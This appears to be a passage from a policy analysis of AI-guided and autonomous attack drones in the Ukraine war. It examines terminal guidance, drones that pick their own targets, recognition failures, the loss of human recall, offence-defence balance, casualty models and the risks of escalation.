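It is unclear how common drones with terminal guidance became in Ukraine. Pavlov and Hunder reported in November 2025 that Ukraine had introduced dozens of guidance systems and installed some of them in thousands of drones. The Kyiv Independent calls terminal guidance "fairly standard issue" on small attack drones. This seems to conflict with the New York Times, which judged at the end of 2025 that drones under full human control were far more common. Both could be right if most units had some guided drones but used mostly ordinary ones.

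The newest evidence suggests wider use but gives no percentage. In *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, Axe (2026) writes that Ukraine widely adopted terminal guidance for short-range quadcopters in 2025 and for mid-range fixed-wing drones in 2026. He argues that this largely solved the problem that had disillusioned Jajcay. Ukraine builds millions of the short-range drones each year and tens of thousands of the mid-range ones. Axe is a commentator explaining a successful campaign against Russian supply convoys, and he does not separate the effect of the guidance from that of the longer range or the weakened Russian air defences.

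Bondar reports in her 2026 study that every mass-produced version of Russia's Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone, has basic terminal guidance as standard. Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 of one version in September 2025, compared with roughly 400 Lancets, an older and much more expensive attack drone. Russia must think the guidance works well enough to be worth the money, since it puts it in such a cheap drone.

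### Why all three goals press on the human link

Speed, reach and durability each give engineers a reason to reduce the pilot's role. Waiting for approval from a targeting cell or a pilot wearing goggles slows an attack. Each piloted flight also occupies a trained person, which limits reach, and an enemy can cut the radio link between that person and the weapon, which makes the weapon less durable.

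Onboard software eases all three problems. A drone that recognises and attacks a target by itself doesn't wait for approval, occupy a pilot during the attack or need a radio. This helps explain why a military can end up with less human control than anyone asked for. An officer who requests protection from jamming may receive a module that also lets one crew launch far more attacks, and the next commander will want to use it for that.

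Even terminal guidance, which leaves the choice of target to a person, makes the supply of trained pilots less of a constraint. A standard Ukrainian pilot course takes about five weeks, and Jajcay thought its graduates still needed practice. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use the autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day. Azhnyuk hopes that full autonomy would multiply Ukraine's small-drone force "by a factor of 100", although he admits that he can't yet foresee mass deployment.

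Fibre-optic drones show that this outcome isn't inevitable. They defeat jamming as thoroughly as software does, yet the pilot can watch the target and turn the drone away until the last moment. They give an army durability without more speed or fewer pilots. If a manufacturer argues that jamming makes autonomy necessary, an assessor should ask why a fibre-optic cable wouldn't work instead.

Long-range drones have good reason to use software instead of a cable, because a cable of 40 or 50 kilometres can't reach a convoy 150 kilometres behind the front. Software is also cheaper, now that a long spool costs $2,500 and Azhnyuk's module costs $70. But a cable is a workable alternative for a drone that flies ten kilometres. In mid-2025 it roughly doubled the cost of such a drone, and a government could decide that keeping a pilot in contact is worth the extra money.

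### Drones without a link

The Russian V2U goes beyond terminal guidance. Those Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 had mobile network modems, so an operator could probably have contacted them. According to Bondar, those recovered in October and November had no modem or other means of external communication.

This is good evidence that nobody could steer or recall the later drones. The case that they also chose their own targets depends on the software Ukrainian specialists recovered and how the drones behaved.

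In the most striking report, from May 2025, seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then made coordinated attacks. Bondar treats this as evidence that the group chose its own targets. But the incident happened before the recovered examples lost their modems, so an operator might have redirected the drones. It would be much stronger evidence if investigators knew that the drones had no working link.

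The Institute for the Study of War covered what appears to be the same drone in June 2025. It cited reports that Russia was launching 30 to 50 a day in test groups of two to six, and that the drones selected targets without an operator's approval. But the institute concluded that neither side was using AI drones at scale and that talk of an immediate revolution was premature. It thought both armies needed more time, testing and money, and that cheap piloted drones would remain essential for months.

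That judgement was reasonable at the time, but terminal guidance has since spread to mass-produced drones on both sides, including those that Ukraine sends after supply trucks. Teslova (2026), in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, quotes Nick Brown of Janes as saying that Ukraine could launch hundreds of Hornet drones toward a rough area more than 100 miles away and let AI direct them onto the targets they find. In the same report, Barros, an analyst at the institute that had called the revolution premature, argued that the use of such technology showed the war was not a stalemate.

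There is also new evidence that some Russian drones pick their own final target, including the one that killed three people at the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Meduza reports that it flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals, and that Ukraine says Russia has tested such drones in the area since May. Fedorov, by then a former defence minister, said Ukraine is also testing systems in occupied Crimea that select targets independently. Nobody has reported deaths from those tests.

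Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* cites Bondar as saying that, if the findings are confirmed, this would be the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with this kind of AI targeting. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) and reports from several other outlets make the claim in their headlines without that condition. They all rely on the same New York Times investigation, so they are not independent evidence for the claim.

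The type of drone may matter more than whether it was the first. Investigators identified the drones in Zaporizhzhia as Molniyas. Three months earlier, Bondar had written that the mass-produced Molniya's software followed contrast and movement and could not identify what kind of object it was following. If the Ukrainian findings are right, Russia has put target recognition into one of its cheapest and most numerous airframes. The computer inside costs a few hundred dollars, so cost would do little to limit wider use. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, notes that resellers supply the computer in Russia although its American maker, Nvidia, doesn't sell it there.

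These weapons are still experimental, and probably only a small share of either side's drones are autonomous. The institute's description of a revolution that had not arrived still fits autonomous weapons fairly well, though it no longer fits terminal guidance.

### Reaching a target and recognising it

A drone that resists jamming can still attack the wrong thing, because its software may misidentify objects in weather, light or places that differ from its training data. Jamming tests measure only whether the weapon keeps working without its radio, so they don't detect these errors.

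Footage from January 2024 shows a Russian Lancet drone lock on to an armoured vehicle, veer off at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. In a more recent test in western Ukraine, a surveillance drone photographed a parked car and passed the images to an attack drone, which had to find the car by itself. Light rain blurred the attack drone's camera and sent it off course for about 20 minutes before it recovered. Jamming did not cause either failure. Over a town, a drone that is off course for 20 minutes could come across many cars that look like its target.

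Recognition is especially weak at the distinctions that law and ordinary decency most require. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that Ukrainian software could tell a tank from a person but could not reliably tell a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. One reason is that much of Ukraine's training footage comes from cheap analogue cameras.

Local training can make the problem worse when a weapon is used somewhere new. Ukrainian developers often train their models for one type of drone and one sector of the front, which is a sensible way to get good results from little data. But software trained on static trenches may do badly in a suburb, and its hit rate in the trenches would not show that.

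The Zaporizhzhia drone also seems to have had trouble with its surroundings. Ukrainian experts think it was heading for propane tanks, but it hit the wall of a building beside them. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told the reporters that developers had trained the system in virtual reality to track particular objects. Simulated petrol stations may not prepare software for everything around a real one. *AI sama izbrala tarčo, trije mrtvi* reports that residents of the city have started to hang plastic sheets over gas tanks to confuse the cameras. The sheets may protect the tanks, but a drone that can't find a tank may hit something else.

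Durability makes recognition errors more harmful because fewer things interrupt them. Suppose one drone in 50 heads for a civilian vehicle by mistake. Over 1,000 flights, this causes 10 such strikes if jamming brings down half of all drones, and 20 if it brings down none. In the second case, there is also no pilot watching who might notice the error.

An assessor should ask a manufacturer for two separate results: the share of drones that reach their selected object under jamming, and the share of selected objects that are lawful targets of the intended kind, measured in places the developers did not use for training. A weapon that scores 90 per cent on the first and 80 per cent on the second hits a correct target in 72 per cent of flights and a wrong one in 18 per cent. A brochure that gave only the 90 per cent figure would be accurate but very misleading, because that figure includes the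 hits on wrong targets.

### What is lost without recall

A person who can still reach a weapon in flight can respond if a bus pulls up beside the target, soldiers surrender, or a colleague realises that the vehicle is an ambulance. Markus Reisner, an Austrian colonel, pointed out after the Zaporizhzhia strike that a human pilot can hesitate or change his mind at the last moment, even from far away. He doubted that a machine would ever be capable of mercy.

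Armies have always used weapons they can't call back, such as artillery shells. These weapons differ in how much can change between the last human decision and the impact, and in how much the person knew when deciding. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone with terminal guidance covers its last kilometre in 36 seconds. If its link fails at the start of that kilometre, the crew can't stop it during those 36 seconds, but they chose a target they could see.

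A drone that flies at the same speed to an area 100 kilometres away and then looks for a target cannot be recalled for at least an hour. When it attacks, the person who launched it may not know what it has found. A Shahed on a long flight to fixed coordinates can be out of contact for much longer, but its planners know which building it should hit. The most worrying weapons are those that spend a long time out of contact and attack targets that no person has chosen.

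A working link doesn't guarantee restraint. A pilot who intends to kill civilians will not use it to spare them, and one who sees a blurred picture for three seconds may have no chance to reconsider. In Zaporizhzhia, a person had apparently selected the petrol station, and local officials told reporters that petrol stations and propane tanks were among the regular targets of the tests. An operator with a link might have called off the attack on seeing three people there or gone ahead anyway, but the drone's design removed that choice.

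Designers can choose whether a weapon that loses contact continues the attack, turns back or deactivates itself. An enemy with a jammer could easily defeat a weapon that always abandons the attack. The central conflict between durability and human control is that making a weapon better at resisting enemy interference may also make it harder for its own side to stop.

### Drones that wait and groups that regroup

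Some crews land a fibre-optic drone beside a road and leave it there for several hours until a vehicle passes. The drone can wait this long because it communicates by cable, which saves the battery power a radio transmitter would use. One flight can therefore threaten a road for much of a day, so a count of launches would understate the danger to drivers.

Frequent attacks can effectively close a road without destroying much of its traffic. A Ukrainian soldier near Pokrovsk said in July 2025 that Russian drones hit two or three vehicles a day on one highway, forcing troops to carry supplies on foot, according to the Institute for the Study of War. The report doesn't specify whether those drones waited by the road or resisted jamming, but it suggests that an army can disrupt supplies with few successful attacks.

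The pilot of a fibre-optic drone still sees the target vehicle and decides whether to attack. If developers replaced the cable with software that picked targets, a drone waiting beside a road would resemble a landmine that can fly to its victim. An order to cease fire would not reach it. Its battery would eventually run out, which would make it less dangerous than a mine, but the explosive would remain beside the road.

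Durability can belong to a group of drones as well as to a single one. Bondar describes V2Us flying in formations of six or seven, apparently keeping one another in sight. When air defences shoot one down, the others take evasive action and then return to formation. She notes that this account is an inference from observation.

Numbers alone give a group some protection. If each of six drones has a 50 per cent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one arrives is about 98 per cent, even without coordination. Coordination affects which targets the survivors hit. Suppose six drones each have a different target and three are shot down. If the drones can't communicate or observe one another, the three that arrive hit their original targets, and the most important target may escape. A group that reassigned targets could hit the three most important ones every time.

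There is no public evidence that V2Us can do this. If later drones can, defenders would gain less from shooting down part of a group, and they would have to destroy nearly all of it to protect their most valuable site. The people who launched the group would also know less about what each drone would hit, since that would depend on which others survived.

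## Attack, defence and the length of wars

Weapons that hit more often and from further away could end a war sooner, or they could stop both armies from moving and prolong it for years. Which happens depends partly on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether current weapons make it easier to take territory or to hold it. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, treat a 1978 article by the political scientist Robert Jervis as the foundation of the subject. Jervis suggested looking at how well a dollar spent on attack does against a dollar spent on defence, and at how much a side gains by striking first. The spending comparison is more relevant to how long a war lasts, since the advantage of striking first mainly affects how a war starts.

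In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann express the spending comparison as a ratio. If an attacker needs forces worth $3 million to take land from a defender whose forces cost $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1 in the defender's favour.

"Attack" here means taking territory. A drone that blows up a supply truck is attacking in the everyday sense, but it may be helping an army hold its ground. Conversely, Kallenborn points out in *Swords and Shields* that systems for shooting down incoming missiles can protect an invading force.

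Jervis thought that a strong defence makes peace easier to keep, because a state can protect itself without threatening its neighbours. Once war starts, though, it tends to produce a stalemate that neither side can break without enormous losses. In 1914 most European leaders expected a war with fairly low losses in which the attacker would gain. Trenches and machine guns instead led to a deadlock with terrible casualties. These defences also helped the German army keep the part of France it had taken, so a strong defence can protect an invader's gains as well as its victim's remaining land.

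*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* reaches a related result with a formal model of two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. States do best when defence is very strong, because they need few arms to deter an attack. When offence is very strong, wars are likely but tend to be smaller and quicker. States do worst in between, where they must arm heavily to deter each other and the wars that break out are large. Ukraine looks like an in-between case, because its defences did not deter Russia in 2022 but have since been strong enough to prevent a conquest.

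### The case for each side

An attacker can choose when and where to strike. If it sends more drones than the defender can shoot down in the time available, some will get through. Kallenborn describes military work on cheap swarms that would destroy air defences so that expensive crewed aircraft could follow safely. AI can also search intelligence for weak points in a defence.

Defenders can use much of the same technology, and it may help them more. Attacking soldiers have to leave cover and move, while defenders can stay hidden, so constant aerial surveillance hurts the attacker more even when both armies fly the same drones. A common rule of thumb is that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength at the point of attack. Suppose 100 soldiers hold a position and drones stop half of anyone who approaches. The attacker must then send 600 soldiers for the required 300 to arrive,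 and the larger force is easier to spot.

Kallenborn adds that a defender knows the ground and can alter it to confuse an attacker's machines. He also expects defensive autonomous weapons to be cheaper because they don't need to move. The war in Ukraine gives little support to this, since one of the country's most useful defensive weapons has been a small flying drone that an attacker can buy for the same price.

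How much autonomous weapons would help defend Taiwan depends heavily on how China attacks. The Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan*, a study of the Pentagon's Replicator programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems, argues that the US needs such weapons to help defend the island. They could work close to the Chinese coast without risking crews, and they would force China to spread its defences over many more targets. But the study also argues that China is more likely to blockade Taiwan than invade it, and that American leaders would probably not use fully autonomous weapons to fight a blockade, partly because of the risk of escalation. It also predicts that Chinese jamming and anti-aircraft fire would limit what less autonomous weapons could do.

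### When both sides add more of the same weapon

In these arguments, the balance between attack and defence is a fixed property of a weapon. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that it can also depend on how many of the weapons there are. As both sides add more, the attacker tends to benefit at first and the defender later.

In their illustration, a front has ten places where an attack could come. An attacker needs twice the defender's strength at a place to break through, and at most 1,000 soldiers can usefully fit in each place. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its soldiers evenly. The attacker sends 1,000 soldiers to each of as many places as it can. Each defender stops two attackers, and the rest get through.

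| Soldiers on each side | Defenders at each place | Places attacked | Attackers who break through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 1 | 800 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 2 | 1,200 |
| 3,000 | 300 | 3 | 1,200 |
| 4,000 | 400 | 4 | 800 |
| 5,000 | 500 | 5 | 0 |

The two armies are equal in every row. With 1,000 soldiers each, the attacker can easily overwhelm one thinly held place. With 5,000 each, the defender has no thinly held places, and the attacker can't compensate by crowding more soldiers into one place.

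Missile attacks on a ship probably don't follow this pattern. If the defender fires one interceptor at each missile, and each interceptor has a 90 per cent chance of stopping its target, then on average 10 missiles get through in an attack of 100, and 100 in an attack of 1,000. The defender stops the same share of missiles in both attacks, but the ship takes ten times as many hits in the larger one. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that any defender could fire enough interceptors to form a complete wall, because the interceptors would get in one another's way.

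Drones might shift the advantage towards the defender. Defending drones could hover around a target, coordinate, and take on several attackers one after another, so a large enough group might close the airspace completely. Garfinkel and Dafoe call such a shift "plausible but far from certain". They wrote in 2019, when attacks by large armed swarms were speculative, and such attacks are still mostly speculative.

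Their invasion model also assumes that the defender can't tell where the attack will come. That assumption is weaker on a front that drones watch all day. If a defender sees troops gathering and can fly its own drones to that sector within minutes, it doesn't need to station 500 soldiers at every point in advance. This may be why Ukraine has held long stretches of its front with very few soldiers.

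### How far Russia advanced in 2025 and 2026

Russia's advance almost stopped in 2026. Hindustan Times' *Ten Months of War to Gain 46 Square Miles* (2026), a republished Wall Street Journal report, gives the Institute for the Study of War's totals for Russia's territorial gains in 2025 and in the first ten months of 2026. Critical Threats' *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 1, 2026* (2026) contains the institute's assessment for October, and Факти ICTV's *Скільки території окупувала Росія у листопаді 2026 року* (2026) reports the institute's figures for November.

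| Period | Russian gain | Average per month | Russians killed or seriously wounded, by Ukraine's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4,850 km² | 405 km² | – |
| January to October 2026 | 119 km² | 12 km² | – |
| October 2026 | −27 km² | – | 54,400 |
| November 2026 | 20 km² | – | 68,104 |

The monthly rate fell by about 97 per cent between 2025 and the first ten months of 2026. Meanwhile, Ukraine's count of Russian casualties reached a record in October and another in November, when it averaged about 2,270 a day. *Les pertes de l'armée russe ont doublé en un an* (Saillofest, 2026) reports that Russian losses doubled in a year, and that from January 2025 to November 2026 they tended to be higher in months when Russia gained less ground.

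The figures for Russian casualties come from Ukraine, and the Wall Street Journal could not verify the one for October. They may still show the trend correctly if Ukraine's method of counting hasn't changed. Losses and slow progress may be linked because better Ukrainian weapons both kill more soldiers and stop the rest, or because Russian commanders are sending in more troops after earlier attacks failed.

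Russia suffered about 347 casualties for each square kilometre its troops seized or consolidated in November. *У листопаді армія Путіна зазнала рекордних втрат* (Факти ICTV and OBOZ.UA, 2026) reports a figure of about 3,424 soldiers for each square kilometre captured. This widely repeated figure is misleading because it divides the month's casualties by Russia's net gain of 19.89 square kilometres. Russian troops took 196.51 square kilometres but lost ground elsewhere. In October the net gain was negative, so the same calculation would give a meaningless negative number.

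### Assaults, supply and evacuation

Since 2025 Russia has mostly attacked with tiny groups of infantry who try to slip past Ukrainian positions on foot while drones hunt them. A Ukrainian officer told the Wall Street Journal that Russian troops outnumbered Ukrainians by about 6 to 1 at Dobropillia, Russia's main target in late 2026. That is double the ratio traditionally thought necessary for an attack. He said most assault groups were destroyed before they reached Ukrainian positions. Russia made small gains there in November but failed to cut the road from Dobropillia to Kramatorsk.

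Small groups are harder to detect but too weak to exploit a gap in the defences. Russia therefore tried vehicles again. OBOZ.UA reports the Institute for the Study of War's assessment that Russian forces made more mechanised assaults in November, using the autumn weather to drive deep into the kill zone before the infantry got out. These attacks didn't bring significant gains either.

Supply may have mattered more than the fighting at the front line. Small drones already filled the front in 2025, yet Russia took about 405 square kilometres a month. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War attributes the change in 2026 to Ukraine's mid-range strikes. In 2025, Russian trucks could drive to within about 20 miles (32 kilometres) of the front with little fear of attack. Now the strikes leave Russia's front-line troops short of ammunition and make it hard to bring up new troops.

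Barros' explanation is convincing, but it covers the whole campaign, not just the guidance software. The cities Russia still wants in the Donetsk region are also heavily fortified, which would have slowed its advance anyway.

Wounded soldiers have to travel back along the same routes. Kateryna Bondar told a CSIS event in May 2025 that the most useful jobs for Ukraine's ground robots were carrying supplies and evacuating the wounded, because the robots spare soldiers from making the trip. Difficult evacuation can raise the death toll even if no more soldiers are hit. Zelensky claims that a much larger share of Russian casualties now die, and one reason could be that fewer of the wounded reach a hospital.

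### The counterattack at Lyman

Ukraine's attack near Lyman in September 2026 is the best evidence that drones can help an army advance. Mid-range drones first hit Russian supply lines. Ukrainian forces then surveyed Russian positions and struck Russian drone pilots as the main assault began, which let tanks and infantry move forward. Andriy Biletskiy, whose corps carried out the attack, said it had retaken 107 square miles (277 square kilometres) by mid-October and caused about 8,000 Russian casualties.

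That is more than twice the area Russia gained along the whole front from January to October. Barros concluded that heavy vehicles can move again if an army prepares the ground this way. He added that the corps is one of Ukraine's best and had ample resources, so other units may not be able to repeat its success.

The attack worked because Ukraine had temporarily taken away the Russians' ability to watch and strike. On a front where both armies have working drones, the defender has the advantage. But an army that can blind its opponent in one sector may be able to attack there, and AI could help it do so, for example by finding enemy drone pilots faster.

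For now, the difficulty of advancing also protects the territory Russia has already taken. *Russian gains in Ukraine restricted in November*, an Arab News article carrying an AFP analysis, puts this at about 19 per cent of Ukraine. A stalemate on the ground doesn't stop either side from causing harm far behind the front, and the article also reports that Russia has stepped up its air strikes on Ukrainian cities.

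### Lanchester's model, step by step

A simple calculation with Lanchester's model shows why deadlier weapons don't necessarily cause more deaths in total. The model, which is the source of the square law that RAND applied to fleets of fighters, assumes that an army's daily losses depend only on how many enemies are still fighting and how effective each one is.

Suppose 10,000 soldiers fight 8,000, and every 100 soldiers on either side remove one opponent a day.

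1. On the first day, the larger army removes 10,000 × 0.01 = 100 opponents. The smaller army removes 8,000 × 0.01 = 80.
2. The second day starts with 9,920 soldiers against 7,900. The larger army now loses 79 and the smaller one loses 99.
3. The smaller army keeps shrinking faster, which means that it does less and less damage. After about 110 days it has nobody left, and the larger army has 6,000 survivors.

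When both armies have equally good weapons, the difference between the squares of their sizes stays constant as they fight. If 10,000 soldiers fight 8,000, that difference is 10,000² − 8,000², or 36 million. When the smaller army has been wiped out, the larger one therefore has 6,000 survivors, the square root of 36 million.

The two armies lose 12,000 soldiers between them, or about 109 a day on average. If both get weapons that are twice as effective, every stage of the fight takes half as long. It ends after about 55 days with the same 6,000 survivors and the same 12,000 losses, but average daily losses double to about 218.

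The result changes if only one army gets the better weapons.

| Who gets weapons that are twice as effective | Length of the fight | Survivors | Total losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 110 days | 6,000 from the larger army | 12,000 |
| Both armies | 55 days | 6,000 from the larger army | 12,000 |
| Only the larger army | 45 days | 8,250 from the larger army | 9,750 |
| Only the smaller army | 99 days | 3,740 from the smaller army | 14,260 |

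A weapon that strengthens the side already winning makes the fight shorter and less deadly. One that saves the weaker side from defeat raises total losses, because it makes the two sides more evenly matched. Those losses may be worth accepting, particularly for a country resisting an invasion.

### Adding replacements

Real armies recruit to replace their losses. If each army does so every day, the sizes stay at 10,000 and 8,000. Together they lose 180 soldiers a day with the old weapons and 360 with weapons that are twice as effective. Neither army shrinks, so the fighting continues until something else stops it.

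| What stops the fighting | Total losses with the old weapons | Total losses with the better weapons |
|---|---|---|
| A ceasefire after one year | 65,700 | 131,400 |
| The smaller army runs out after 36,500 replacements | 65,700, after 365 days | 65,700, after about 183 days |

Better weapons double the toll if a ceasefire comes on a date unrelated to losses, but they bring the same losses sooner if the war lasts until one army runs out of recruits. Even without better weapons, replacements raise the toll from 12,000 to 65,700.

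Russia seems to be between these cases. According to Critical Threats, it is recruiting fewer soldiers than it loses, which would eventually force it to attack less. That could take a long time, because a large army can shrink for months before it has to stop attacking, some of the wounded return, and a government can offer more money or conscript more people. An assessor would also need figures for Ukraine's losses and recruitment to judge which army will run short first.

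Drones are much easier to replace than soldiers. If machines do more of the fighting, a shortage of soldiers will put less pressure on a government to end the war. Soldiers might die at a lower rate in such a war, but it could last longer, and drones could still reach civilians.

### What the model leaves out

In Lanchester's model, soldiers never hide, retreat or surrender. A real army may retreat or surrender after losing a fraction of its strength, which would end the fight earlier and save lives on both sides. The model also leaves out civilians, supply routes, territory and the benefit a defender gets from cover.

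The model's most doubtful assumption when applied to Ukraine is that a soldier's effectiveness stays the same. When drones make it dangerous to gather in large groups, soldiers spread out, and each drone finds fewer targets. A weapon that is twice as effective on a test range may cause much less than twice the losses, so the model can't predict the length of a real war.

### When better weapons shorten a war

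Better weapons on both sides are most likely to shorten a war when armies can still advance and neither can replace its losses quickly. A short border war between two small armies might meet both conditions. Total losses could then stay about the same, as in the model, or fall if the losing side gives up early.

AI weapons are most likely to prolong a war when they make moving more dangerous than staying in cover and both sides can keep replacing their soldiers and drones. Neither army can then win on the ground, but both can keep fighting. Ukraine in 2026 fits these conditions better than those for a shorter war, with record Russian casualties and a front that barely moved. The drones may also have prevented a Russian victory, so a longer war doesn't prove that Ukraine would have been better off without them.

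Very heavy losses could still persuade a government to negotiate. Supporters of deadlier weapons often rely on this argument, and it could prove right about Russia, but the evidence so far is against it. By Ukraine's count, Russia lost more than 40,000 soldiers every month from July to November 2026, and it was still attacking at the end of November.

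## From crisis to war: whether the weapons make escalation likelier

The war in Ukraine shows how AI weapons affect a war that has already begun. They may also affect whether a dispute becomes a war, and whether a small war becomes a large one. Both are forms of escalation, which means a rise in the violence, scope or number of parties in a dispute or war. In 1965 the American strategist Herman Kahn described escalation as a ladder from diplomatic protests to all-out nuclear war, and researchers still use the image.

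AI weapons raise three main worries about escalation. Fast weapons may leave leaders less time to think and more to gain from striking first. Uncrewed weapons may lower the political risk of using force. And when a machine attacks, the other side may be unable to tell whether anyone intended the attack. Each worry has a serious counterargument, and the best experiments so far support one of these counterarguments.

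### Less time to think and more to gain from striking first

A crisis is safest when neither side thinks it must attack before the other does. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, calls this condition strategic stability. Governments may still choose to go to war when it holds, but not out of fear that they will lose their forces if they wait.

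A simple calculation shows how weapons can change this. Suppose a leader expects a war to cost her country 40 units of harm if it strikes first and 100 if the rival does, while peace costs nothing. If she thinks the rival will attack with probability *q*, waiting costs 100 × *q* on average. Striking first therefore looks cheaper once *q* is above 40 per cent. In general:

**Striking first looks cheaper if q > cost of striking first ÷ cost of being struck first**

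| Weapons on both sides (invented numbers) | Cost of striking first | Cost of being struck first | Striking first looks cheaper if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's weapons | 40 | 100 | 40% |
| Faster weapons with longer range | 30 | 150 | 20% |
| Forces that mostly survive a first strike | 80 | 100 | 80% |

Speed and reach lower the threshold because they let an attacker find and hit more of its rival's forces before the rival can respond. Each side's fear of attack can also increase the other's. If each leader knows that the other's threshold has fallen to 20 per cent, each has reason to think an attack more likely.

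Durability can make a crisis less likely to escalate to war. An army with thousands of cheap drones at hundreds of sites can't lose most of them in a single strike, so its rival gains little by attacking first. But drones that resist jamming also make a surprise attack more reliable, so the effect depends on whether durability helps the attacker or the defender more.

Before the drone war in Ukraine, researchers were already worried that decisions at machine speed would leave too little time for the human judgement on which de-escalation has relied. Kempkey and colleagues cite Altmann and Sauer's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017) and Horowitz's *When Speed Kills* (2019), among other works, for this concern. They also report that American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, or nearly three a week, and that people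 had to assess every one. A machine that mistook one in a thousand of these alarms for a real attack would probably have done so at least once in those years.

In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system Oko showed an incoming American nuclear attack. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction. The incident involved neither machine learning nor a fast weapon, but an officer with less time or more faith in the computer might have passed on the warning.

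Fast conventional weapons could also put pressure on nuclear forces. The article on strategic stability explains that a government might fear losing a conventional war before it could make a reasoned decision, and so might plan to launch its missiles as soon as it detects an attack or let local commanders decide whether to launch. Drones that can track mobile missile launchers in real time would add to the pressure, since some countries rely on those launchers to retaliate.

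The article also presents the opposing case, that leaders generally want to control escalation themselves and so have good reason not to hand the most important decision to a machine. American policy since 2022 has required a person in every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Countries that are confident they could retaliate after a first strike have the least reason to take risks with AI. On this view, the danger is greatest where a country's nuclear forces are vulnerable, and AI matters mainly when it makes those forces more vulnerable.

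This reply is convincing about nuclear weapons, but less so about drones. A navy that would never automate a nuclear launch might still let its patrol drones return fire, which is how a flash war could begin. However, there is no publicly known case in which fear of a rival's AI weapons led a government to attack first.

### Why force may become politically cheap

Governments find it easier to justify an attack at home if it puts none of their own soldiers at risk. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) argues that this makes wars more likely. A strong country that sends machines against a weak one will face less public anger over its own dead. Between equally strong countries, autonomous weapons encourage small clashes that could grow into larger wars.

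The argument applies even to accurate, discriminate weapons. Simmons-Edler and colleagues assume that the weapons kill no more civilians than soldiers would, and they expect the problem to get worse as the technology improves, because better machines can replace more soldiers. More wars could kill more people in total even if each one kills fewer. They also expect weaker countries to turn to terrorism and assassination, since those countries could no longer deter an invader by killing its troops.

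The paper draws on earlier scholarship and doesn't test how leaders behave, but other researchers have tested the first step. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) reviews studies that found American presidents, national-security officials and the public all more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft.

Lin-Greenberg disagrees about the next step, from small clashes to larger wars. He argues that a country which loses a drone has less reason to retaliate than one which loses a crew, because it has lost less and its people are less angry. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia took no visible action. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The comparison is useful because the two cases involve the same countries only weeks apart, although a jet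 is also more valuable than a drone.

### Lin-Greenberg's war games

To isolate the effect of the crew, Lin-Greenberg ran seven war games with 28 people who had military experience. He randomly assigned them to teams of three to five, each of which played American military planners in a dispute between two invented countries, Katunia and Dakastan, a US ally. In every game, Katunia shot down an unarmed American surveillance aircraft over Dakastan. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone, while the other three read that it was a crewed plane and that all four people on board had died. Each team had 30 minutes to write a plan.

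None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended a military strike, while all three teams that lost a crew did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference to their choices, the chance that random assignment would have given the crewed plane to exactly the three teams that chose strikes is 1 in 35. The discussions also fit his explanation. Players joked about the lost drone, and one team agreed: "We are not going to war over a Predator." An army colonel whose team had lost a crew said that the gloves were off.

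The teams that lost drones still responded by moving flights away from the border, proposing sanctions or flying a show of force, and one threatened to strike if Katunia attacked again. Most worried that ignoring the loss would make the US look weak.

Lin-Greenberg then gave a similar scenario to 158 American officers in a survey. On average, they chose a milder response to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed plane, even when the plane's pilot survived. This makes it less likely that the result from the seven small games was due to chance.

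However, all the players were American, and no opposing team reacted to their moves. Elected leaders might also pay more attention to public anger than officers do. A country with few drones might react more strongly to losing one, and repeated losses could wear out anyone's patience. Most importantly, the drones had remote pilots, so the games don't show how a government would respond after an autonomous weapon attacked its forces.

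His finding also has an awkward consequence. If nobody retaliates for a lost drone, rivals may shoot down more of them, and Lin-Greenberg found signs of this in another war game. Lin-Greenberg (2025), in *The Remote Revolution*, concludes that drones make conflict more frequent but less likely to escalate. Whether they cause more wars overall depends on which effect is larger:

**Wars that start from incidents = number of incidents × chance that an incident becomes a war**

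Suppose crewed aircraft cause ten incidents a year, each with a 2 per cent chance of starting a war. On average, that would mean one war every five years. If drones triple the number of incidents and halve the risk of each, wars become more frequent, averaging one every three years and four months. If drones triple the incidents but cut the risk of each to a quarter of its original level, wars become less frequent, averaging one every six years and eight months. These numbers are invented, and nobody appears to have good estimates of the real ones.

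Restraint also depends on whether people die. Lin-Greenberg's teams held back because they had lost only a machine. If a drone kills soldiers, as Iranian drones did at a base in Kuwait in 2026, the soldiers' government has much the same reason for anger as if a pilot had dropped the bomb.

### The drone that Iran shot down in 2019

On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down an RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large US Navy surveillance drone. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) argues that the incident could have started a wider war, since tensions were already high after the US left the nuclear deal with Iran. President Trump approved retaliatory strikes, then called them off shortly before they were due. He said a general had told him the strikes would kill about 150 people, which he considered disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. The US carried out a cyberattack instead.

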